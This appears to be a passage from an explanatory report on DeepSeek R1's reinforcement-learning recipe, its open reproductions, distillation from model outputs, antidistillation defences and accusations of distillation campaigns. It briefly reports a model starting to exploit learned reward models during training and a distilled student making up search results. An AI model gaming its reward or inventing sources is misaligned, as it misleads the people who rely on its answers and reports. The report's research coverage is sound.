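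$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

GRPO adjusts the weights *θ* to maximise the average, over many questions, of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − *ε* to 1 + *ε* with the nearest end of that range. With *ε* = 0.2, making the correct bus answer more than 1.2 times as likely in one update would bring no further gain. In the first reinforcement learning stage for R1, DeepSeek used a much looser setting, *ε* = 10, which allows a ratio of up to 11. It found that low values discarded the training signal from many tokens, while high values could make training unstable.

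The last term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model *π*<sub>ref</sub>:

$$D_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}-1$$

If the current model is twice as likely as the reference model to write an attempt, *D<sub>i</sub>* is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1, or 0.19. DeepSeek set *β* to 0.001, so this term had little weight. It also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps. R1-Zero could therefore move far from V3-Base over the course of training.

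The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), judges attempts with the help of a value model, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from a partly written answer. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computing. Its predictions are also hard to get right for long chains of thought, since the model being trained may correct a bad start later. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of a value model. But this saving doesn't explain R1's success. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on MATH with a smaller model, PPO did nearly as well as GRPO after careful tuning.

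### What R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a vote over 16 attempts. Its answers also got longer during training, although DeepSeek had not asked for this. Words associated with checking and correcting, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common.

The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment". But at step 8,200 DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, which it says caused a sudden jump in both answer length and accuracy. The longer limit may also explain part of the rise in "wait".

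The *O1 Replication Journey* team had built corrections into its training examples by hand and by search. R1-Zero learned to make them because they led to more correct answers. V3-Base had already seen a lot of mathematical reasoning in its training text, though, so reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen habits that the model occasionally showed from the start. (Whether R1 also learned from OpenAI's outputs is a separate dispute.)

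### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at maths but poor at writing and general questions. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages.

1. **A small supervised stage.** DeepSeek collected correct and readable solutions from R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. V3-Base then trained on a few thousand of these examples.
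2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This was much like R1-Zero's training, with an extra reward for the proportion of words in the right language.
3. **A large supervised stage.** The model from stage 2 wrote several solutions to each of many problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole collection.
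4. **Final reinforcement learning.** DeepSeek combined automatic checks on reasoning problems with learned reward models that scored answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. It used the learned scores in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model started to exploit them if training went on for longer.

The table shows the scores, in percent, of R1-Zero and of the model after each stage. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. In AlpacaEval 2.0, another model judges the answers to general requests.

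| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Stage 1 lowered the AIME score by 19 points, and the next two stages brought it back to R1-Zero's level. The simplest version of the recipe, a strong base model plus reinforcement learning with automatic checks, could therefore produce nearly all of R1's ability in competition maths. The other stages mostly made the model pleasant to use and useful for other tasks.

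The training was cheap. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for about 80 hours to train R1. Including the creation of the supervised examples, it puts the total cost at $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 per hour. This excludes the cost of training V3-Base, and DeepSeek's breakdown has no entry for staff or earlier experiments.

### R1's scores beside o1's

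DeepSeek compared R1 with o1-1217, the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. It used OpenAI's published scores because it had trouble accessing the API from mainland China. The table adds the scores OpenAI announced in September. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces ratings, which work like chess ratings for competitive programmers.

| Test | o1-preview (September) | o1 (September) | o1-1217 | QwQ-32B-Preview | R1-Zero | R1 |
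|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 44.6 | 74.4 | 79.2 | 50.0 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MATH | 85.5 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 90.6 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3 | 77.3 | 75.7 | 54.5 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,061 | – | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | – | – | 63.4 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | – | – | 48.9 | – | 43.2 | 49.2 |
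| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | – | – | 61.7 | – | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | – | – | 47.0 | – | 30.3 | 30.1 |

R1 was level with o1-1217 on maths and contest programming. The 0.6-point difference on AIME 2024 means little because the exam has so few problems. On AIME 2025, which was too new to be in R1's training data, o1-1217 was slightly ahead, scoring 80% to R1's 75%. R1 was well behind on obscure facts, which reasoning can't supply if the base model hasn't learned them. On GPQA, R1 scored lower than even o1-preview, although the less polished R1-Zero equalled o1-1217.

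R1 also lacked some abilities that an agent needs. It couldn't use tools such as search engines and calculators. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because the tests run slowly and hold up training. It acknowledged that R1 was not much better than V3 at this work. On code editing, R1 scored less than four points above V3 and eight below o1-1217.

However, o1 cost about 27 times as much to use as R1. Interconnects lists o1's price as $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, compared with $0.55 and $2.19 for R1. R1's licence also let companies build on the model and train other models on its outputs.

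### Ingredients that were already public

DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm as a way to save computing resources. DeepSeek used it to improve a 7-billion-parameter maths model, which then beat all open models of up to 70 billion parameters in the paper's comparison. Junxiao Song, who proposed GRPO, was also a core contributor to R1 and introduced its automatic rewards for maths, so the company already had experience with the method.

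Training with verifiable rewards was public before R1 too. Tülu 3, an open project from the American research institute Ai2, had used it in its last training stage. According to Interconnects, whose author worked on Tülu 3, that project's models were usually trained for hundreds of steps, whereas R1-Zero was trained for thousands. He described the first stages of R1's recipe as scaled-up versions of ideas that people had already discussed at length.

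One of DeepSeek's smaller experiments suggests that an outsider could have built a modest reasoning model before o1 existed. DeepSeek applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, too early to have learned from o1's outputs. The algorithm was also public by then. The resulting model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

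But someone who tried this with a small model could easily have given up. Early in its work on R1, DeepSeek tested models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers tended to become repetitive as they got longer. Reinforcement learning worked well only once DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more, and even then the base model limited the result. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps, about the same as QwQ-32B-Preview and 31 points below R1-Zero.

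Before September 2024, outsiders probably lacked a reason to train a large model for thousands of steps, and OpenAI's graphs gave them one. This is a guess, since DeepSeek doesn't say how much the announcement influenced its plans, but it would explain how several groups produced reasoning models within a few months without knowing OpenAI's algorithm.

### How long did it take?

"About four months" is the 130 days from o1-preview to R1. Other end points give quite different answers.

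| What outsiders had | Time since 12 September 2024 |
|---|---|
| A small model trained to imitate o1's style of reasoning (*O1 Replication Journey*) | 26 days |
| A downloadable reasoning model with a higher AIME score than o1-preview (QwQ-32B-Preview) | At most 110 days |
| Open weights, an outline of a working method, and maths scores level with o1's (R1) | 130 days |
| Details of DeepSeek's training data, settings and infrastructure | At least 6½ months |
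| An open model level with o1 on a combined score from several tests (R1-0528) | 8½ months |

The reproduction lag depends on what counts as a working open version. If reasoning at length is enough, the lag was 110 days or less, because QwQ-32B-Preview could do that and came out in 2024. But it scored almost 19 points below o1-preview on GPQA, so if the open version must be broadly comparable, the lag runs until R1's release.

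The disclosure lag was also 130 days if an outline of the method counts as disclosure. DeepSeek disclosed its own method, which may differ from OpenAI's, and its first report was incomplete. The day after the report's release, Interconnects complained that it left out the training data, the exact rewards and the software for large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek added much of this in a revised report, which dates from April 2025 at the earliest because it includes test results collected that month. The revised report says that DeepSeek has released the data, but has "xxx" where the address should be.

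The 8½-month figure comes from Cloutier and colleagues, who combined several tests of reasoning into one score. R1 began 12.1 points behind o1 on this score, and DeepSeek closed the gap in May 2025 with an updated version, R1-0528. This is a matching lag, like the 130 days for AIME, but it is twice as long because the combined score also covers areas in which R1 was weaker. Cloutier and colleagues also claim that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That is surely an exaggeration, but it is consistent with R1's weaknesses in software engineering and tool use.

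The choice of starting point matters just as much. R1 came out 34 days after the date of the o1 version that DeepSeek compared it with. This interval makes open developers look faster than they were, because they had been able to study o1-preview since September. By the time R1 came out, OpenAI also had a stronger model, o3, although the public couldn't use it yet.

If Q* was an early form of o1, the 14 months from the first Q* report to R1 are the better measure of how long OpenAI's lead lasted. The 130 days better indicate how long a lead lasts once competitors can use the product.

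## How did reasoning training spread once DeepSeek had published its method?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models. It had made the smaller ones by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples from R1. Anyone could run all eight models and read an outline of how DeepSeek had trained them, but nobody outside the company could repeat the training. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, DeepSeek had kept back its training data, including the 800,000 examples, and its settings for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It had not released its training code either, as TechCrunch reported in *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025).

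Some groups outside DeepSeek had R1 solve problems and trained smaller models on its solutions. Others tried to reproduce the reinforcement learning from DeepSeek's report.

### The $30 reproduction

In one of the earliest and cheapest attempts, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues applied R1-Zero's kind of training to a base model with 3 billion parameters in late January 2025. *TinyZero*, their project page, puts the cost at under $30. The model practised multiplication and Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 6 and 50 can reach 68 with 50 + 3 × 6. A program can check such answers instantly. The model learned to search for solutions and verify its own work.

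TinyZero reproduced the effect of DeepSeek's training on two narrow tasks. That is a long way from a model that can compete with o1, but it showed that someone with a small budget could watch the method work. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that the team claimed to have reproduced DeepSeek's chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30* was closer to the truth. In *Mini-R1*, Schmid then turned the Countdown experiment into a tutorial with code that readers could run, although he warned that it was slow and needed a lot of compute.

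### The same recipe on ten base models

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, March 2025) tried the R1-Zero recipe on ten base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. It trained each model with GRPO on about 8,000 school and competition maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. All ten models improved. The average score over six maths tests rose from 27.6% to 49.6% for Mistral-Small-24B, from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 45.9% to 61.9% for Qwen-2.5-32B.

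But following DeepSeek's report too closely could ruin the training. DeepSeek's recipe rewarded correct formatting. When Zeng and colleagues penalised any answer outside the required box, Llama-3.1-8B wrote longer and longer answers without getting better at maths. It had often reached correct answers in the wrong format, and the penalty discouraged those too. The problems also had to suit the model. Mistral-7B got so few of the hard problems right that it had almost nothing to learn from, and its training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B did worse when trained on easy problems than on hard ones.

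The experiments also cast doubt on some claims about what reinforcement learning had taught the models. Most open reproductions used Qwen models, and Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B already checked their work and backtracked before training. Training hardly changed how often they did this, whereas in Mistral-Small-24B the share of answers showing these behaviors rose from almost none to about half. A team that saw a Qwen model correct itself after training could easily have credited the training with something the base model already did.

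### The missing details

ByteDance and Tsinghua University published the most direct test of DeepSeek's recipe on 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1. DeepSeek had reported that reinforcement learning took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model to 47% on AIME 2024. *DAPO* (2025) reports that plain GRPO reached only 30% with the same base model. The researchers then added five corrections, one after another.

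| Training method | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore attempts that run into the length limit | 36 |
| + let unlikely tokens become likely faster | 38 |
| + penalise very long attempts gradually | 41 |
| + give every token equal weight | 42 |
| + replace questions that teach the model nothing | 50 |

The final version, DAPO, beat DeepSeek's result in half as many training steps.

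Replacing uninformative questions brought the largest gain. Under GRPO, a question teaches the model nothing if its attempts are all right or all wrong. As the model improves, it answers more questions correctly every time. DAPO's developers used batches of 512 questions with 16 attempts at each. If 200 questions in a batch have uniform results, the update depends on the other 312 and becomes noisier. DAPO discards those 200 and keeps drawing new questions until the batch is full of ones that satisfy

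$$0<\text{number of correct attempts}<G$$

where *G* is the number of attempts per question. This requires extra attempts, so half as many steps doesn't mean half the computing.

The change for unlikely tokens concerns GRPO's clip function. With the usual setting of *ε* = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.2% in one round. A token at 90% could rise to 108%, so in practice it has no upper limit. Common choices therefore become more and more certain while rare ones barely move, and soon the model's attempts at a question are nearly identical. DAPO uses separate lower and upper limits:

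$$\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})$$

Here *ρ* is the token's new probability divided by its old one, *ε*<sub>low</sub> stays at 0.2, and *ε*<sub>high</sub> is 0.28. If a token's probability starts at 1% and rises by the maximum allowed in each of ten rounds, it reaches about 12% with the new limit and 6% with the old one.

DeepSeek had also loosened this limit for R1 but didn't disclose the change until its revised report, which came out after DAPO, so outsiders had to work it out for themselves.

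The developers released DAPO's training code and 17,000 maths problems. They had rewritten many of the problems so that the answer was a whole number, which a program can check more reliably than a formula. If the original answer was (3 + √5)/2, they could ask for the sum of 3, 5 and 2 instead, making the new answer 10.

Methods other than DAPO's also closed the gap. Zhang and colleagues list Open-Reasoner-Zero, which got 48.1% from the same base model with ordinary PPO, and VAPO, which reached 60.4% with a modified PPO. They conclude that the algorithms differ little in theory and that most of the work went into making training stable.

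### Training on R1's solutions

Copying R1's reasoning was simpler, because R1 shows its full reasoning trace and its licence allows people to train other models on its outputs. A typical project collected problems, had R1 solve them, threw out the wrong solutions and fine-tuned a smaller model on the rest. These are the reported results for Qwen models with 32 billion parameters.

| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024 (%) |
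|---|---|---|
| AM | 1,400,000 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek's own distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0 |
| Light-R1 | 76,000 | 73.0 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 16,700 | 63.3 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 |

(LIMO also used solutions from people and other models.) The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models* concluded from the survey that the quality of the examples matters more than their number. The table only partly supports this. Light-R1 matched DeepSeek's model with a tenth of the examples, probably because its developers had selected hard problems, but the projects with about a thousand examples were roughly 16 points behind. The projects also started from different versions of Qwen and tested their models in different ways.

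The OpenThoughts project covered maths, science, coding and puzzles, and released its dataset. In June 2025, Guha, Marten and colleagues set out the project's data recipes in *OpenThoughts*.

Hugging Face had a more ambitious plan. In January 2025 it announced Open-R1, which was to replicate R1 in a few weeks with the help of a cluster of 768 Nvidia H100 chips. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) divides the work into three steps:

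1. Reproduce DeepSeek's small distilled models by training on R1's solutions.
2. Reproduce the pure reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero.
3. Take a base model through the whole multi-stage process.

Hugging Face declared step 1 of Open-R1 complete on 26 May, 126 days after R1's release. It had published 350,000 verified solutions from R1 and a recipe for OpenR1-Distill-7B, a model trained from the same base as DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model. Hugging Face's model scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's on AIME 2024 (52.7% to 51.3%), GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, and 4.5 points lower on MATH. The project includes a script for GRPO training, but neither of the later steps is marked as finished, and its news ends with the 26 May announcement. Open-R1 therefore needed the finished R1 to reproduce the reasoning ability of one of DeepSeek's small models.

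### Gains that shrank in a re-test

A lead of 1.4 points on AIME 2024 means very little. The test has 30 problems, taken from that year's two exams, so each correct answer adds 3.3 points. DeepSeek reported 55.5% for its 7-billion-parameter distilled model, while Hugging Face lists the same model at 51.3% in one table and 50.8% in another.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much such scores can vary. They ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices of tokens. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random those choices are, also moved scores by up to 15 points, even when they were averaged over several seeds. Running the same model on a different computing cluster could change its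 score by up to 8 points. One model scored 22.2% with one piece of testing software and 17.7% with another.

The researchers then re-tested published models, using ten seeds for AIME and the best settings they could find for each model. The table shows AIME 2024 scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Project | Starting model | Originally reported (%) | Re-test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8.6 → 24.0 | 20.7 → 22.7 |
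| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3 → 15.6 | 3.3 → 14.0 |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model | 28.9 → 43.1 | 28.7 → 37.0 |

In the first row, the two scores after training are nearly the same, and almost all of the difference is in the starting score, so most of the reported gain probably came from testing the untrained model under poor conditions. Training did raise that model's MATH score from 64.3% to 76.9%, but Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Another project, Open-RS, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but its models' improvement over their starting point turned out not to be statistically significant. Among the reinforcement-trained versions of DeepSeek's distilled models, only DeepScaleR had solid gains across the tests.

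Some gains were also specific to one exam. A project called LIMR raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 20.7% to 30.7%, but the model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. Test problems in the training data may partly explain results like this. Zhang and colleagues found that, of the projects that trained on reasoning traces, only Light-R1 and LIMO explicitly reported a proper check for such overlap.

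The gains from training on R1's solutions held up better in the re-test. OpenThoughts' 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from. Its successor scored 53.0% and 41.0%. But on MATH, a test the successor's developers had left out of their announcement, the score fell from 88.3% to 81.6%.

Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that reliable, scalable recipes for reinforcement learning were still lacking, but they tested models with at most 7 billion parameters, so the finding doesn't apply to DAPO. DAPO's scores are averages over 32 runs. If single runs vary by about 5 points, their average has an error of about 1 point (5/√32), far too small to explain a rise from 30% to 50%. The one- and two-point steps in DAPO's table are less certain.

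### Fully open reasoning models

DAPO published its code and the problems used in training, but it started from Qwen, a base model whose training text Alibaba had not released. Outsiders could therefore repeat the last stage of training but could not find out why the base model already checked its own work before that stage.

*Olmo 3* (2025), released that November by Ai2, the institute behind Tülu 3, made the earlier stages of training public as well. Ai2 provides the training data and intermediate versions of the models along with the final weights, so researchers can trace a model's reasoning back to text it trained on. Ai2 describes Olmo 3 Think, which has 32 billion parameters, as the strongest fully open reasoning model. It scored below Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 of the same size on reasoning tests, but Ai2 had trained it on about a sixth as many tokens.

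Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning directly to much larger base models. *Ring-Zero* (July 2026) does so with a trillion-parameter model and cites both DAPO and SimpleRL-Zoo.

A team building a moderate-sized reasoning model can now start from public data, code and worked examples for every stage. But Olmo 3's largest model is about a twentieth the size of R1, and rerunning R1's training would still require the data that DeepSeek did not release.

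## How much can be copied from a model's outputs?

DeepSeek shows R1's full reasoning and lets anyone train on it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict training competing models on their models' outputs, and they hide or summarise the reasoning. But any customer can save their models' answers, and training on a thousand of them can be enough to change how another model works.

### The behaviour without the method

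In its original form, distillation trains a small model, the student, on the probabilities that a larger one, the teacher, gives to every possible next token. After "25 − 9 =", a teacher might give "16" a probability of 97% and "15" a probability of 2%, and the student learns both numbers. A customer normally sees only the text, in this case "16". Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that people now use "distillation" loosely for training on text alone. This is ordinary fine-tuning. For a question *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y<sub>n</sub>*, the developer adjusts the student's weights *θ* to maximise

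$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

This formula includes the teacher's text but nothing about how the teacher learned to write it. A student trained on R1's solutions learns to check its work, but the student's developer doesn't find out which problems DeepSeek used, how it set the rewards or how it kept the training stable. Distillation can therefore shorten the matching lag for a technique without shortening the disclosure lag. Developers who have only the outputs must go back to the teacher for more, because they can't apply the method themselves to a better base model or a new kind of problem.

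### Copying o1 and Gemini

The Shanghai team that had tried to reproduce o1 through tree search soon found an easier way, which Part 2 of *O1 Replication Journey*, dated 25 November 2024, calls a shortcut. The researchers collected olympiad-level maths problems and kept those with numerical answers. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B on solutions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten in longer, more detailed steps, so that the model would get used to the format. Then they fine-tuned it on tens of thousands of long solutions from OpenAI's API.

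The fine-tuned model solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for the smaller o1-mini. On MATH it scored 87.2%, compared with 85.5% for o1-preview and 90.0% for o1-mini. The team had matched o1-preview in competition maths 74 days after its release, using nothing more advanced than supervised fine-tuning, though one extra AIME problem isn't a meaningful lead. A caption in the paper calls the model a distilled o1-mini, and if o1-mini was the teacher, the student still solved eight fewer AIME problems.

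The student also copied habits that it couldn't use. In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned a general Qwen model on 10,750 examples in Chinese and English, drawn from about 5,000 of the o1 solutions. After the training, experts rated its answers to planning questions more highly. But its score on one set of Chinese factual questions fell from 69.1% to 62.7%, partly because it wrote as if it had used a search engine and made up the results.

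The team published the result as a warning. It believed many groups were distilling o1 without saying so, which made their progress look more original than it was. It also argued that a distilled model can't perform much better than its teacher, and that researchers who rely on distillation don't learn to develop techniques themselves.

Two months later, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed how few examples a copier needs. The researchers gathered 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the remaining 24,496, they picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

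They also added a trick called budget forcing, which needs no training. When the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaces it with the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the added "Wait" it recounted and found three. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
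| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-32B | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (the teacher) | – | 60.0 | – | – |
| o1-preview | – | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

With budget forcing, the student solved one fewer AIME problem than its teacher. It beat o1-preview on both maths tests but scored almost 14 points lower on graduate-level science. The results come from single runs, so the AIME scores could easily be several points too high or too low.

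Only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces ended in a correct answer, according to the model that graded them. Since nearly half were wrong, the student must have learned mostly how to approach problems. A thousand examples also can't teach a model much mathematics, so Qwen presumably already knew most of what it needed and the traces taught it to keep working. Training on a thousand examples picked at random gave much worse results on AIME than training on the chosen thousand, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the chosen set. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) records that a later version, s1.1, used traces from R1 instead of Gemini.

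### Why developers hide reasoning traces

OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's chain of thought, and s1 shows why. Another reason to hide a trace is that it may repeat parts of the system prompt or private information given to the model, which a summary can leave out. But customers lose something when the trace is hidden. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* that full traces help people follow a solution, check it and learn from it.

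Ding and colleagues developed a method that keeps the information in a reasoning trace but removes the model's self-talk and reorders its intermediate conclusions. A person can still follow the reasoning, but student models trained on it did worse. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposes changing how the teacher model chooses tokens, so that the trace still leads to a good answer but makes poor training material.

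This second defence did badly in a later test. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) applied it at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. Students trained on the altered traces were worse at first, but after a round of reinforcement learning, those from the two milder settings had almost caught up with a student trained on normal traces. The strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, but few customers would pay for a teacher with such reduced accuracy.

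### What answers and summaries still give away

If a developer shows only answers and summaries, a copier could train on those. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov at Cornell Tech tested this in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), with R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini as teachers. They also trained students on plausible chains of thought that another model wrote to fit each answer and summary. The table shows the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on JEEBench, a set of hard exam questions in physics, chemistry and maths.

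| What the student trained on | Teacher: R1 (%) | Teacher: GPT-5.4 mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Answers | 21.6 | 27.6 |
| Answers and summaries | 24.0 | 1.6 |
| Answers and reconstructed traces | 36.3 | 31.6 |
| Answers and real traces | 43.7 | – |

Training the student directly on answers made it worse, and training it directly on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries left it almost unable to do the test. Hiding the traces does therefore protect a model against the simplest kind of distillation.

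Reconstructed traces worked better. With R1 as the teacher, they gave the student about half the benefit of the real traces (8 points out of a possible 15.4). With GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, the student gained only 3.3 points over the untrained student. A weak open model helped produce these reconstructions. When the researchers used R1 for that step instead, the student trained on GPT-5.4 mini's reconstructed traces reached 43.7%, but training directly on R1's own traces gave the same score, so a copier would have gained nothing on this test by using the closed model. The method makes more sense when the closed model is far better than any open one, as the researchers say.

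Javaheri and colleagues think that such tests stop too early, because a serious competitor would follow distillation with reinforcement learning. In their experiments, students trained on reconstructed traces initially did worse than those trained on full traces. After reinforcement learning, the gap on harder maths problems essentially disappeared, both with an open teacher and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning also beat either method alone.

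A measure called pass@*k* helps to explain this. It is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A student that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. Reinforcement learning can build on that one success, but it can't build on a problem the student never solves. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation was better at raising pass@*k* for large *k*, while reinforcement learning was better at raising the success rate of a single attempt. Copied traces therefore only have to be good enough to get the student to succeed sometimes.

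The student models had at most 3 billion parameters in the experiments that combined the two methods, and all the tests were in maths. Nobody outside the companies knows whether summaries from a frontier model would be as useful to a student model hundreds of times larger.

### The accusations

Suspicion of DeepSeek began with R1. In January 2025, news reports said OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models.

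Three American developers made wider accusations in February 2026. On 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American developers in a letter to the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI also said that Chinese companies had moved from collecting chains of thought to longer processes that included data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning. The same day, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at reproducing Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

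In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, reports that Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic reported another 28.8 million exchanges by operators it linked to Alibaba.

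SCSP warns that these counts come from the accuser and that nobody has independently verified them. The counts are also a poor guide to how much each company gained. DeepSeek's total is less than 1% of the first 16 million, yet it is 150 times the number of examples in s1.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, alleges that six companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The six are the three that Anthropic had already accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The US agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. They also say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million for V3 is misleading because it leaves out the true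 cost of data obtained through distillation.

The advisory's account of R1 conflicts with the models' release dates. It says that DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and most of the twelve are newer than both. The agencies may have meant later versions such as R1-0528, but that wouldn't explain GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after the period the advisory gives. The list also omits o1, the obvious teacher for a model meant to rival it. And the skills that the advisory says DeepSeek copied, such as legal work, creative writing and agentic functions, are mostly not the ones in which R1 matched o1. The advisory's claims about other models fit the release dates better, for instance that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

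### The replies

When *Nature* reviewed DeepSeek's paper on R1, the company told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It conceded that the base model had trained on text from the web, which would include some AI-generated text (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Scientific American's reprint of a September 2025 *Nature* news story).

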